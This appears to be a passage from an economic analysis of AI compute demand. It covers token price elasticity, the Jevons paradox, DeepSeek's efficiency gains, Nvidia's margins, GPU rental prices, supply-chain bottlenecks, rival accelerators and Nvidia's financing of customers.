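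OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1% of all inference. Its customers are mainly developers who want to be able to switch models, and by 2026 its largest applications were mostly coding agents and other agents. Its figures exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the laboratories' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The fall from 64% to 23% therefore reflects the choices of customers who can leave easily, and is weak evidence about what a bank that has built a closed model into its systems would do.

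OpenRouter's growth rate is less distorted than its market shares, at least for tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that its token volume grew no faster than the volume Google reports across its products. But customers' spending on OpenRouter rose between 10-fold and 30-fold a year, while OpenAI's total revenue about tripled and Anthropic's rose 4.5-fold.

The amount of computing needed per token also varies by model. A customer who moves from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B to DeepSeek's V3 can use eleven times as many tokens with about the same amount of arithmetic. When traffic moves towards smaller or sparser models, token counts rise faster than the demand for chips.

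### Whether this is the Jevons paradox

Taboga calls the rise in Nvidia's revenue "Jevons paradox in practice". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly said that free AI means more demand for chips, according to the headline of International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Nvidia was giving away a model that runs on a single graphics processor, which makes sense for a company that expects the model's users to buy chips.

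But the paradox is a claim that efficiency causes compute demand to rise, and growth after a price cut doesn't prove that it did. In the earlier model, efficiency raises compute demand only if the elasticity is greater than one. If demand at a given price (A in the formula) grows quickly enough, chip sales rise even when the elasticity is 0.5, but they would have risen more without the efficiency gain.

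The fall in price gives some idea of how much A must have grown. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a token from a model of given quality fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 6.4 over eighteen months. The table divides the 109-fold growth on OpenRouter between this fall in price and everything else, for several assumed elasticities.

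| Assumed elasticity | Growth due to the lower price | Growth due to other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 3.7 | × 30 |
| 1.1 | × 7.7 | × 14 |
| 2.5 | × 109 | × 1 |

Price alone explains the growth only if the elasticity is about 2.5, more than twice the 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated. With an elasticity of 1.1, cheaper AI would have multiplied use by almost 8, and other causes would have multiplied it by another 14. The calculation treats OpenRouter as the whole market, so some of the growth from other causes may come from developers discovering OpenRouter.

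Customers also didn't pay much less per token. According to Demirer and colleagues, the average price of input tokens on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025, while output tokens cost between about $2 and $4 per million. Developers used the savings to move to better models. If demand depends on the average price customers actually pay, lower prices can't explain the growth, because that price hardly fell.

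### Estimates of the response to price

Demirer and colleagues provide the most careful estimate of the elasticity. Several cloud companies often host the same open model at different prices, so model quality can't explain why one host gets more traffic than another. Using 32,539 observations, the study relates each host's daily tokens to its price, controlling for its speed, its delay before answering and the longest text it accepts.

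| What the comparison holds constant | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on each date, and each host's usual traffic for it | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model removes this problem. The last estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so on its own it isn't enough to tell whether the elasticity is above one.

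The elasticity estimate also reflects how customers choose between hosts. Suppose a host with a fifth of a model's traffic cuts its price by 10% and serves 11% more tokens, with three-quarters of the increase coming from other hosts of the same model. Total use of the model rises by only 0.55%. The average price falls by about 2%, so the elasticity for the model is about 0.28. The elasticity for the whole market would be lower still if some of the new customers came from other models.

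OpenRouter's software may exaggerate the response further, because it automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues concluded that their results count against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They drew no conclusion about the long run, since companies can take years to decide how to use AI and won't change their plans over a brief price difference between hosts.

Zhang and colleagues used 11,004 weekly observations of 261 model versions to estimate how a model's share of tokens changes with its price when capability is held constant. They found an elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical version. They had hoped that DeepSeek's release of V3 and R1 would create a natural experiment by forcing rivals to change their prices. But rivals barely changed their list prices in the eight weeks after R1, and the same calculation gave similar results for any other eight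 weeks. The 0.7 therefore reflects differences between expensive and cheap models, and it will be too low if the expensive ones have advantages that the capability tests miss.

Another estimate comes from cases where developers changed the price of an existing closed model. After allowing for customers who switch slowly, the estimate was 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49. Such price changes are rare, and the estimate again concerns a model's share of the market, not the market's size.

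*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that also uses OpenRouter's data, describes demand as inelastic overall but finds some evidence of the Jevons paradox among cheap, fast models. As these models became cheaper, developers built them into more products and used them for longer texts and more attempts, the same pattern Jevons described in ironmaking. The models were also improving, so it is hard to say how much of the growth in their use came from lower prices.

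If cheaper or better models quickly expand the market, total traffic should jump when one is released. Demirer and colleagues looked for such jumps in 2025 and found only one clear case, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1; otherwise, total traffic stayed on trend. Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took traffic from earlier Sonnets, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became popular without other models immediately losing traffic. Testing the Jevons paradox would require varying the price of AI for the whole market at once, which no published study has done.

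### New uses and rivalry

Much of the growth that price can't explain came from changes in what people ask AI to do. Reasoning models use more tokens per question, and agents read files, run programs and check their own work before they answer. Zhang and colleagues report that coding agents' token use per request nearly tripled, from about 41,000 to 118,000. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies by use.

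The effect on chip makers depends on why the requests became longer. Some developers must have let agents run longer because tokens were cheap. Others did so because newer models could finish jobs that older ones couldn't, and those developers would have bought more tokens even at the old price.

Competition between laboratories also created demand for computing that has little to do with token prices. A frontier model loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of its first-year decline to newer models from other companies. They estimate that a laboratory that stopped releasing models while its rivals kept improving would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. At least three-quarters of what laboratories spend on new versions therefore goes to replacing capability that competitors have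 made obsolete.

Spending on replacement is worth as much to a chip maker as any other spending while it lasts. It continues whether or not efficiency improves, provided that the laboratories' investors keep paying. But because chip sales include this spending, strong sales don't show that final customers' demand for AI is growing at the same rate.

### Who pays for it

Companies and consumers outside China spent an estimated $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026, according to the technology analyst Azeem Azhar in an interview published by excessreturnspod (*Full Transcript*). The Atlanta Fed (2026) surveyed US companies and expected their AI spending to rise from $1,358 per employee in 2025 to $2,068 in 2026, or about $280 billion in total. The two estimates cover different countries and probably different kinds of spending, but both show real demand.

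They are also small next to the cost of the data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $305 billion on capital investments in the first half of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair because equipment lasts for years. Spread over five years, $305 billion comes to $61 billion a year, which customers could plausibly cover. Six more months of investment at the October rate would add $84 billion a year.

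The cash flow of the largest buyers is already under strain. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus its capital spending, was about −$5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported. According to a brokerage note carried by 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026), the four big US companies' cash capital spending in the third quarter was 108% higher than a year earlier, while their operating cash flow was only 10.4% higher. By then, only Microsoft still covered its investment from its operations.

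Those growth rates can't both continue for long. If a company's capital spending equals its operating cash flow today, another year at the same rates would take spending to 1.9 times cash flow. The company would have to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to pay the difference. Some of the demand for chips since 2025 therefore depended on how willing lenders and shareholders were to supply money. Alphabet and Microsoft could at least show them growing sales, as both reported strong growth in cloud computing in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*).

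Many of Nvidia's newer customers have fewer financial resources than the hyperscalers. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's sales in the October quarter were $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to other data-centre customers, including specialised AI clouds. The second group had almost tripled its purchases in a year and accounted for more than half of the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It includes CoreWeave, whose bonds yielded more than 15% in October. Nvidia has also raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, so a sudden halt in orders would hurt it more than before.

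### How much of DeepSeek's gain was news

An efficiency gain should move a share price only if it is larger, or comes sooner, than investors expected. Algorithms had been improving quickly for years by January 2025, so an analyst who forecast data-centre revenue of $224 billion for Nvidia had implicitly assumed some rate of progress. A gain at that rate gives no reason to change the forecast, whether or not demand is elastic. The same objection applies to optimists who wanted to buy more Nvidia shares because cheaper AI would attract customers, since the price already reflected the expected part of that growth.

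Estimates of the normal rate vary. Epoch AI estimates about threefold a year for pre-training, and Patel and colleagues used fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies each rate to V3, which used one-eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1-405B and came out five months later.

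| Yearly gain | Expected in five months | Unexpected part | Time the trend needs for an elevenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold | 7.0-fold | 26 months |
| 4-fold | 1.8-fold | 6.2-fold | 21 months |
| 6-fold | 2.1-fold | 5.2-fold | 16 months |

DeepSeek was 11 months ahead of the trend at the fastest rate and 21 months ahead at the slowest. Meta had chosen an expensive design for Llama, so other laboratories may have been closer to DeepSeek than Llama was.

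An efficiency gain that only arrives early matters much less to an investor than a permanent change. If other laboratories would have found equally good methods 11 months later, DeepSeek affected only chip sales during those months, and even losing all of those sales would explain little of the 17% fall. To justify the fall, investors had to believe that efficiency would keep improving faster than before, or that R1 had revealed something else, such as a weaker future for the American laboratories.

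The price of using AI was already falling steeply before R1. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that the cost of GPT-4-level capability dropped by around 90% in its first 16 months on the market, or 5.6-fold per year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so that drop had happened by the summer of 2024. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which uses a longer price series, finds that the decline sped up in May 2024, and connects this with an earlier price war that DeepSeek had started and with OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o mini. An investor who followed API prices had therefore seen eight months of faster decline before R1 was released.

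In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

A common estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Some of the best models of 2026 took less than three times as much computation as Llama had two years earlier. The cost of training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would have risen almost sixfold over those two years.

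Investors who sold chip stocks in January 2025 were partly right to doubt that each generation of models would need a much larger training run, since many generations at Anthropic did not. But they wrongly treated the final training run as a guide to all the chips a laboratory buys. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it to find better algorithms. Running the finished models for many more users takes a great deal more compute.

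### Judging the forecast of January 2025

Anyone who predicted in January 2025 that demand for accelerators would fall over the next two years was wrong. But nearly everyone, including those who disagreed with that prediction, underestimated Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue for fiscal 2027 is likely to be about 75% above the consensus at the time and well above the highest forecasts.

A good outcome for Nvidia is only weak evidence that the sellers were unreasonable. In the earlier example, the implied chance that Nvidia would lose much of its value for good was 10% before the price fell and 37% after. Investors who agreed with the earlier price therefore gave a good outcome a 90% chance, and those who agreed with the later price gave it 63%. A good outcome favours the 90% estimate by only 1.4 to 1 (90 ÷ 63).

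Public information at the time already gave investors reasons to doubt a lasting fall in orders. Meta had announced its budget three days before the fall in share prices, OpenAI had shown that reasoning models improve with more computing, and spending on compute had been rising for years while algorithms improved. The rise of coding agents was much harder to foresee. Thane Ruthenis's argument that chip use would fall depended on agents continuing to need close supervision. That was a fair description of them in January 2025, but the prediction proved wrong because the agents improved.

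Nvidia's profits have since grown so much that distant forecasts are no longer needed to justify its closing price of $118.42 on 27 January 2025. The company earned $2.70 a share in the October quarter, or $10.80 a year at that rate. Someone who bought at that close paid 11 times this annual figure. At a required return of 10%, earnings of $10.80 a year forever are worth $108, so the buyer needs almost no further growth to justify the purchase, but does need the profits to last.

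## Chip prices, margins and rival suppliers

Whether Nvidia's profits last depends on whether they come from a chip shortage or from pricing power. New capacity shrinks profits from a shortage, even if demand stays strong, but not profits from pricing power. A 75% gross margin is compatible with either source, so investors also need to look at what happens to the margin when costs rise, what people pay to rent chips, what suppliers earn, and how many rival chips customers buy.

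### Nvidia's gross margin since 2023

Nvidia's margin was already high before DeepSeek released R1. Morningstar's *Nvidia Posts Predictably-Outstanding Results With Strong Forward Guidance* put the adjusted margin at 75% for the quarter to October 2023 and credited Nvidia's "hefty pricing power". Revenue that quarter was $18.1 billion. Three years later, quarterly revenue was more than six times as large and the margin was almost the same.

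| Quarter ending | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 75% (adjusted) |
| October 2024 | 74.6% |
| April 2025 | 60.5% (about 71% without the H20 charge) |
| July 2025 | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (company outlook) | 71–72% |

Export policy caused most of the drop in Nvidia's margin in early 2025, though the drop looks like a delayed effect of DeepSeek. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. This left Nvidia with H20s and parts it couldn't sell, and it took a $4.5 billion charge. Its accounts for the July quarter (NVIDIA, 2026) imply that the margin in the quarter of the charge was 60.5%, and would have been about 71% without it. Nvidia reversed $180 million of the charge in the following quarter, which added 0.4 percentage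 points to that quarter's margin.

The remaining dip coincided with the launch of Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100, and new products usually cost more to make at first. By mid-2026 NVIDIA's margin was slightly higher than the one it had reported for October 2024, before most investors had heard of DeepSeek.

secwatch.observer lists Nvidia's gross margin outlook for the January 2027 quarter as 71–72%. On $130 billion of revenue, a fall from 74.8% to the 71.5% midpoint would reduce gross profit by about $4.3 billion. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which starts at the end of January.

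A seller's response to rising costs helps show whether its prices reflect a shortage or its position as sole supplier. In a shortage with many sellers, the price depends on what buyers will pay for a fixed quantity, so a seller whose costs go up has to absorb the increase. A sole supplier facing a constant elasticity of demand raises its price by the same percentage as its costs and keeps its percentage margin. If Nvidia's prices haven't changed, the outlook implies that its costs per chip have risen by about 13%. If it has passed on each extra dollar of cost and no more, they have risen by about 18%. In both cases, Nvidia has raised its prices by less than the sole supplier in the model would.

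One quarter is too short to show whether Nvidia has pricing power, since it agrees many of its prices well before delivery. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, also brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, so the outlook may reflect another product launch. A return to a 75% margin during fiscal 2028, with memory still expensive, would be much better evidence of pricing power than the past three years of high margins.

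### The price of renting a chip

GPU rental prices respond to a shortage faster than Nvidia's prices do. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* divides the rental market by length of commitment. Customers can rent by the hour, sign a contract for three months to about three years, or take a whole cluster for four or five years, as the large AI laboratories do. Posted hourly prices are easy to find but cover a small part of the market.

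| Price per GPU-hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, Amazon, prepaid blocks | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% |
| H100, Lambda, list price | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +33% |
| B200 (Blackwell), Ornn index | $6.38 (early September 2026) | $8.92 (early December 2026) | +40% |
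| Posted median, chips from 2024 and later | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% |
| Posted median, chips from 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
| Posted median, older chips | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |

The one-year prices come from SemiAnalysis and the Amazon and Lambda prices from IntuitionLabs. The medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* and cover whatever providers list in a given month. The increase for the newest group is misleading because its most expensive chips, the B200 and B300, were not yet on the rental market in October 2024. The 19% rise for chips released from 2020 to 2023 is more informative, because those chips cost more to rent even though they were two years older and had much faster competitors.

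Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, the market assumed that H100 rental prices would fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, customers who wanted to run open-weight models and coding agents took the spare capacity. By March 2026 some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. By then a one-year H100 rental cost more than the $2 an hour that DeepSeek had assumed for the similar H800 in 2024.

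Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell, even though investors use both to measure the same demand. In the earlier model of a shortage, this happens when efficiency improves and demand is elastic, but growth in AI use for other reasons would have the same effect.

Rising chip rents also reduce the margins of companies that rent chips and sell tokens. The price of a token of a given quality has recently been falling at a rate of about 27% every three months. If B200 rents rise 40% in the same three months, a company selling the same model needs 1.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to keep rent at the same share of its revenue.

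### Signs of a surplus

In November 2026 the market began to look less tight. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. New US limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia may have freed up more supply.

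The price indices gave less cause for concern. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reported on 4 December that rents had dipped once after a change in regulation but were otherwise stable, and that the B200's rent was far above its level three months earlier. SpaceX's reduced rent of $11 was still higher than the $8.92 on Ornn's index, so the cut may mean only that SpaceX had been asking too much. Start-ups subletting servers are a more worrying sign, because a customer with spare chips will not order more, and indices built from completed deals would be late to show the surplus.

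### Why rents and chip prices diverge

A buyer should value an accelerator as investors value a share, by adding up its discounted yearly earnings, which are rent minus running costs. This year's rent covers only one of those years, but contracts of different lengths give an idea of rents in later years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 480 per megawatt, so these earnings can be roughly converted to hourly prices per chip.

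| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months, CoreWeave | about $40 million | about $9.50 |
| 3 years, IREN's recent contracts | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| 5 years, Nvidia renting from IREN | $18.2–18.7 million | about $4.40 |
| 5 years, Nscale's average | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| 5 years, Microsoft renting from IREN | $9.7 million | $2.30 |
| Cost of building, spread over 5 years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.05–2.70 |

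Suppose a data centre could earn $40 million per megawatt in its first year, and a five-year contract pays $18.5 million per megawatt a year, or $92.5 million in total. The other four years are then worth about $13 million each, two-thirds less than the first and not far above the cost of building. Part of that decline is due to equipment ageing, and owners accept less in exchange for a guaranteed tenant. Companies also signed these contracts at different times. But a gap this wide suggests that the people who trade computing expect most of today's scarcity rent to disappear within a year or two.

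This is also why the price of a chip need not double when rents double. If the first year's rent rises from $20 million to $40 million and each later year's rent stays at $13 million, the five-year total rises by only 28%.

Nvidia doesn't seem to have raised its prices by even 28%. If its costs had stayed the same, an increase of that size would have lifted a 75% margin to about 80%, but its margin moved by only a few tenths of a point. Over the same period, B200 rents on Ornn's index almost quadrupled, from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $8.92 in early December. The windfall went to companies that already owned chips and had rented them out on short contracts. According to CFi.CN, a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months.

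Nvidia charged less than the market would bear, perhaps because it had agreed prices in advance, or because higher prices would push customers towards rival chips. This suggests that its margin did not come only from the shortage, since it would then have risen with rents. Rents could therefore fall a long way before Nvidia had to cut its prices. At about $2.70 an hour, 70% below the December level, a new data centre would still recover its building cost in five years, though it would have nothing left for electricity and interest.

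### Where the supply chain is tight

Someone has to complete several steps before a chip can earn any rent, and the slowest step limits them all.

TSMC first prints the processors on silicon wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 60 to 70 processors the size of an H100, including any that turn out to be defective. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that capacity was tight for TSMC's N3 process, which is used to make the newest designs. The next step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts each processor beside its memory on a densely wired silicon base, because ordinary circuit boards can't carry enough connections between them. Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023 and 2024.

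Memory is the next limit. HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so memory makers give up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM they make instead. This is how demand for accelerators raised the price of laptop memory. Finally, the finished racks need a building, cooling and electricity.

Suppose there are enough processors for 100 accelerators, enough packaging for 95, enough memory for 80 and enough power for 90. The industry can run only 80 accelerators because memory is the limit. More packaging would not raise that number, and memory makers can raise their prices until buyers give up. If memory makers then expand output to supply 100 accelerators, the industry can build 95 but power only 90, so five sit unused. CFi.CN reports a fear that chip supply will outgrow the data centres able to use it.

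Company results from before the shortage and during it show who was collecting scarcity rent.

| Company and measure | 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, gross margin | −9% | 56% |
| SK Hynix, operating margin | −24% | 58% |
| TSMC, gross margin | 54% | 62% |
| Nvidia, gross margin | 75% | 73% |

The memory makers went from losses to extraordinary profits in two years while selling much the same kind of product to much the same customers. A shortage explains this more easily than lasting pricing power does. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of DRAM to reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Contract prices rose another 20% to 30% in July, the same month ChangXin's stock-market listing helped push down memory shares. If costs don't change, a 25% price increase raises a memory maker's 60% margin to 68%.

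Memory makers, which used to renegotiate prices every few months, have also signed five-year supply contracts. A contract that fixes the price lets the seller keep some of the extra profit from a shortage after the shortage ends, while one that fixes only the volume is worth much less because it guarantees sales but not their price.

TSMC's margin was already above 50% in a weak year for chips, because no other company can make the most advanced processors in comparable volume. The margin rose only modestly when customers were desperate for capacity. Like Nvidia, TSMC has probably charged less than its customers would have paid.

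Nvidia has responded to the bottlenecks by ordering far ahead, which keeps scarce capacity away from competitors. Its supply commitments of $390 billion are about 13 times its cost of goods sold in the October quarter. They may not all be for parts, but if they were, Nvidia would have to sell about $1.4 trillion of products at its forecast margin to use them up.

### Who else sells accelerators

Google's TPU is the strongest substitute for Nvidia's chips, and Google has supplied it to other companies in large numbers since 2025. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars to use up to a million TPUs, which would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. By SemiAnalysis's ratio, a gigawatt could have powered about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300s instead.

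Amazon makes Trainium mainly for its own cloud. It said the same month that a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips was running for Anthropic, which expected to use more than a million by the end of the year. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño. The Information reported in December 2026 that OpenAI was in talks to install it in an SB Energy data centre. Nvidia has secured space with SB Energy for its own systems.

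AMD, like Nvidia, sells to anyone, but it had to offer unusual terms to win OpenAI, a very large customer that had built its systems around Nvidia. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each as the deployment and AMD's share price reached agreed targets. At that day's closing price the shares were worth about $33 billion, or $5.4 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang puts the full cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion, so AMD in effect offered a discount of roughly 11% of the project's full cost.

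Chinese accelerators matter mostly inside China. Huawei made up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system connected 384 chips and delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but used nearly four times the electricity. That makes it a workable substitute in China, where electricity is plentiful. Nvidia already assumes no sales of data-centre processors in China in its outlook. Chinese chips would threaten its margins more if they sold in volume to customers elsewhere, who care more about electricity costs and would need software support.

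Nvidia has absorbed the start-up Groq, another competitor. By August 2026 Nvidia was producing an inference accelerator called Groq 3 LPX, and its accounts show that it paid Groq $2.9 billion in the July quarter.

### How Nvidia's shares responded to rivals' deals

| Date | News | Nvidia | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | OpenAI to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | about −1% | AMD +24% |
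| 23 October 2025 | Anthropic to use up to a million TPUs | about +1% | |
| 25 November 2025 | Report that Meta may spend billions on TPUs | −2.6% | AMD −4%, Alphabet more than +1% |

Only the news about Meta moved Nvidia's shares noticeably, and even that 2.6% fall was within the range of an ordinary day. AMD's larger loss is consistent with investors seeing the TPU as a threat to every company that sells accelerators. Meta also differed from Anthropic, which was short of computing power and could use TPUs in addition to everything Nvidia would sell it. Meta could afford whatever Nvidia charged and was considering Google's chips anyway.

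The fall took about $115 billion off Nvidia's value. At 25 times yearly profit, that is $4.6 billion less profit a year, or around $7 billion of lost sales after allowing for tax and the cost of making the chips. One customer the size of Meta could account for that. Investors don't appear to have concluded that Google would force Nvidia to lower its prices for everybody.

### What CUDA still does

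The largest laboratories have shown since early 2025 that they don't have to use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's chips.

Whether switching to a rival chip saves money depends on a company's size, as it does when companies optimise their software to need fewer chips. If adapting the software takes the same $65 million team of engineers and a rival chip is 20% cheaper for the same work, the savings cover the cost of the team once a company would otherwise spend $325 million a year on computing. Hundreds of smaller companies never spend that much, so CUDA is still a good reason for them to rent Nvidia's chips. Most researchers write models in PyTorch, which hides much of the hardware from its users. Google began working with Meta in 2025 to make PyTorch run better on TPUs, which would make switching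 worthwhile at lower levels of spending.

Nvidia's sales show a similar divide. Its data-centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers grew 195% in the year to October 2026. Growth rates from Nvidia and secwatch.observer imply that sales to hyperscalers grew about 71%, while capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta grew about 84%. The largest buyers may therefore have spent a slightly smaller share of their budgets on Nvidia's products. The comparison is rough because those budgets include buildings and expensive memory, and Nvidia's hyperscale category may not contain the same four companies.

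### Free models

Nvidia gives away AI models, including its Nemotron family, and tunes its software to run other developers' open-weight models well. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where most developers download such models. Free models are a complement to chips: people use the two together, so when one gets cheaper, buyers can pay more for the other.

Suppose a company earns $100 from an AI service and spends $20 on staff and electricity. If it pays $40 to license a model, at most $40 is left for chips. With a free model of equal quality, $80 is left. Nvidia gets the benefit only if the company can't easily buy chips elsewhere and competition doesn't force the company to pass the saving on to its customers.

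Open models also help Nvidia by changing who buys chips. Customers who download an open model will probably run it on Nvidia hardware rented from a cloud company, while those who use Gemini or Claude may be running on TPUs or Trainium. SemiAnalysis names open-weight models among the main causes of the shortage of early 2026. But the strategy has a drawback for Nvidia, because free models push down the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and those two are among the largest final users of its chips.

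### Financing customers

Nvidia increasingly helps its customers pay. It bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier, and its holdings rose from $35 billion to $94 billion. In August it announced financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock and four other firms that are meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. CFi.CN puts Nvidia's guarantees for cloud customers at up to $118 billion. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion. Subtracting the supply commitments leaves about $150 billion for customers.

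The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that suppliers were funding almost all of these customers and that true final demand was tiny. The accounts don't support a claim that strong. Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies equalled 24% of its revenue for the six months, and some of those companies don't buy its chips. The hyperscalers paid for most of their purchases with their own profits.

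A milder criticism is more convincing. Suppose Nvidia invests 100 in a start-up, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips that cost 25 to make. Nvidia reports revenue of 100 and gross profit of 75, but the cash it receives is the cash it invested. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost it 25 for shares in the start-up. That is a cheap way to buy them if the start-up succeeds, but if it fails, Nvidia never made a profit on the deal, even though its accounts showed one in the year of the sale.

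A loan guarantee can also be a hidden price cut. In the earlier loan example, borrowing at 8% instead of 15% was worth as much to a data-centre company as a 16% cut in chip prices. If Nvidia had cut the price of a 75%-margin chip by 16%, its margin on that sale would have fallen to 70%. When it guarantees the loan instead, its reported margin stays at 75%, and the cost appears only if the borrower defaults. Nvidia may therefore have less pricing power over smaller cloud companies than its reported margin suggests.

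Nvidia also supports cloud companies by renting back the chips it sells them. It pays IREN nearly twice as much per megawatt as Microsoft does, according to Cape Fear Advisors' figures. Rents had risen between the two deals, and the Nvidia figure looks higher because it counts only the power that reaches the computers. Still, a cloud company that can show lenders a five-year contract with Nvidia can more easily borrow money to buy Nvidia's chips.

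Nvidia's customers also seemed slower to pay. Unpaid bills rose by $22 billion in the July quarter to $63 billion, or from 45 days of sales to 60, though Nvidia may have shipped more towards the end of the quarter. Cash from operations fell by half, while net income rose slightly.

### Shortage, monopoly and commodity in late 2026

| Part of the supply chain | Closest description | Evidence that would change it |
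|---|---|---|
| DRAM and HBM | Shortage | Margins that stay high after new factories open |
| Short-term rental of accelerators | Shortage | Rents that stay far above building cost into 2028 |
| Long-term rental of accelerators | Close to a commodity | Five-year contracts that pay far more than building cost |
| Advanced chip manufacturing and packaging | Near-monopoly (TSMC) | A second manufacturer with large outside orders |
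| Accelerators for smaller buyers | Pricing power (Nvidia), supported by financing | AMD chips or TPUs spreading among ordinary cloud customers |
| Accelerators for the largest buyers | Pricing power that rivals limit | Nvidia cutting prices or losing orders while chips are still scarce |

Nvidia is the hardest company to classify, because the shortage protects it even though it doesn't collect much of the scarcity rent. While every accelerator sells, customers that add TPUs still buy all the Nvidia chips they can get, so Nvidia doesn't have to match Google's price. Once customers can get as many chips as they want from either company, they will be able to bargain. Nvidia has not yet had to maintain its margin in those conditions at anything near its current sales volume.
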